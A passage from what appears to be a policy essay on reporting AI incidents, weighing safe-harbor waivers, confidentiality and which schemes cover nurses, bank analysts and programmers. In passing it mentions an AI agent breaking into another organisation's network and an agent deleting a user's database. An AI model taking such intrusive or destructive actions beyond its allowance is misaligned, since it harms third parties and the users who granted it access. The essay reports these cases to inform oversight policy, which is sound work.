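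Immunity from fines might not bring in many reports. Suppose a breach that became known would cost a company a $50 million fine and another $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and the company thinks there is a 20% chance that outsiders will discover it. The expected cost of silence is $20 million (0.2 × $100 million). Even with the fine waived, reporting the breach would cost $50 million if the report later became public, so the company would do better to keep quiet. Reporting can become the better choice if outsiders are more likely to find out (at 60%, silence costs $60 million) or if the report stays confidential. This calculation ignores conscience and the extra damage a cover-up does to a reputation, but it suggests that confidentiality and independent detection matter as much as a waiver.

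Secrecy is harder to promise to a company whose agent has broken into somebody else's network, because the victim needs to know. Hoefer also points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants.

The best reply to the objection also comes from aviation, where the FAA has long had a separate arrangement for companies. Under its Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that discovers its own violation can avoid a civil penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the airline tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the conduct at once and makes a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. The airline still has to pay for the fix. An AI developer could get similar terms, with the further condition that it keep evidence as SAFE proposes. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbor arrangements alongside mandatory reporting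 and follow-up checks on the fixes, which would let regulators see whether candor improves before they commit to the arrangements.

Limiting the protection to near misses would answer much of the objection. The ROME case, as Flores tells it, had no outside victim to compensate or notify, so a regulator would have given up little by promising not to punish it. The Hugging Face breach had a victim, so protecting OpenAI from the consequences would have been harder to justify. Aviation similarly excludes accidents. The FAA's promise not to use a report as evidence could extend to more serious events, since the victim and the regulator would still have their own evidence.

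### What these schemes offer a nurse, a clerk or a programmer

These arrangements mostly don't cover people who use AI at work. SAFE's members would be organizations and researchers, and its reportable events concern systems that an AI breaks into, so an AI scribe writing nifedipine in place of ibuprofen would not be reportable. The October practices are for companies that train and test agents, and California's law places its reporting duty on developers of the most advanced models.

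Anyone can use FLARE-AI, so a nurse could report that a public chatbot gave her a dose ten times too high without telling an employer that forbids chatbots. The developer would receive a report of one wrong answer, which it might be able to reproduce if she included her question. Her hospital would not hear about the error, although other nurses there may be asking the same chatbot about doses. If she wants other hospitals to learn from the error, ECRI's network also accepts reports about AI.

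The bank analyst whose AI summary left out a $45,000 transfer has no equivalent of ECRI to report to. To show the fault, she would need to send the account's transactions, which her bank would be unlikely to allow. Without them, her report would show only that a summary was incomplete. The bank may also have built the tool itself, using a model whose developer has never seen the bank's instructions to it. Her report would be most useful to the team that runs the tool, but that team would know her name.

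Programmers are in a better position because they can often see which model and version they used, save the trace and repeat the task, and their complaint usually involves no patient or customer. FLARE-AI could accept a report like Lemkin's about the agent that deleted his database. SAFE would be less likely to accept it, since the agent had his permission to use the database and destroyed nobody else's data.

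None of these schemes protects workers from their own employers. Dickinson Wright notes that one of the biggest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, which may lead an employer to look for someone on its staff to blame. SAFE could counter this through its membership rules. It could ask its members, many of which employ large numbers of people who use AI every day, to sign the kind of agreement that protects railroad workers who report.
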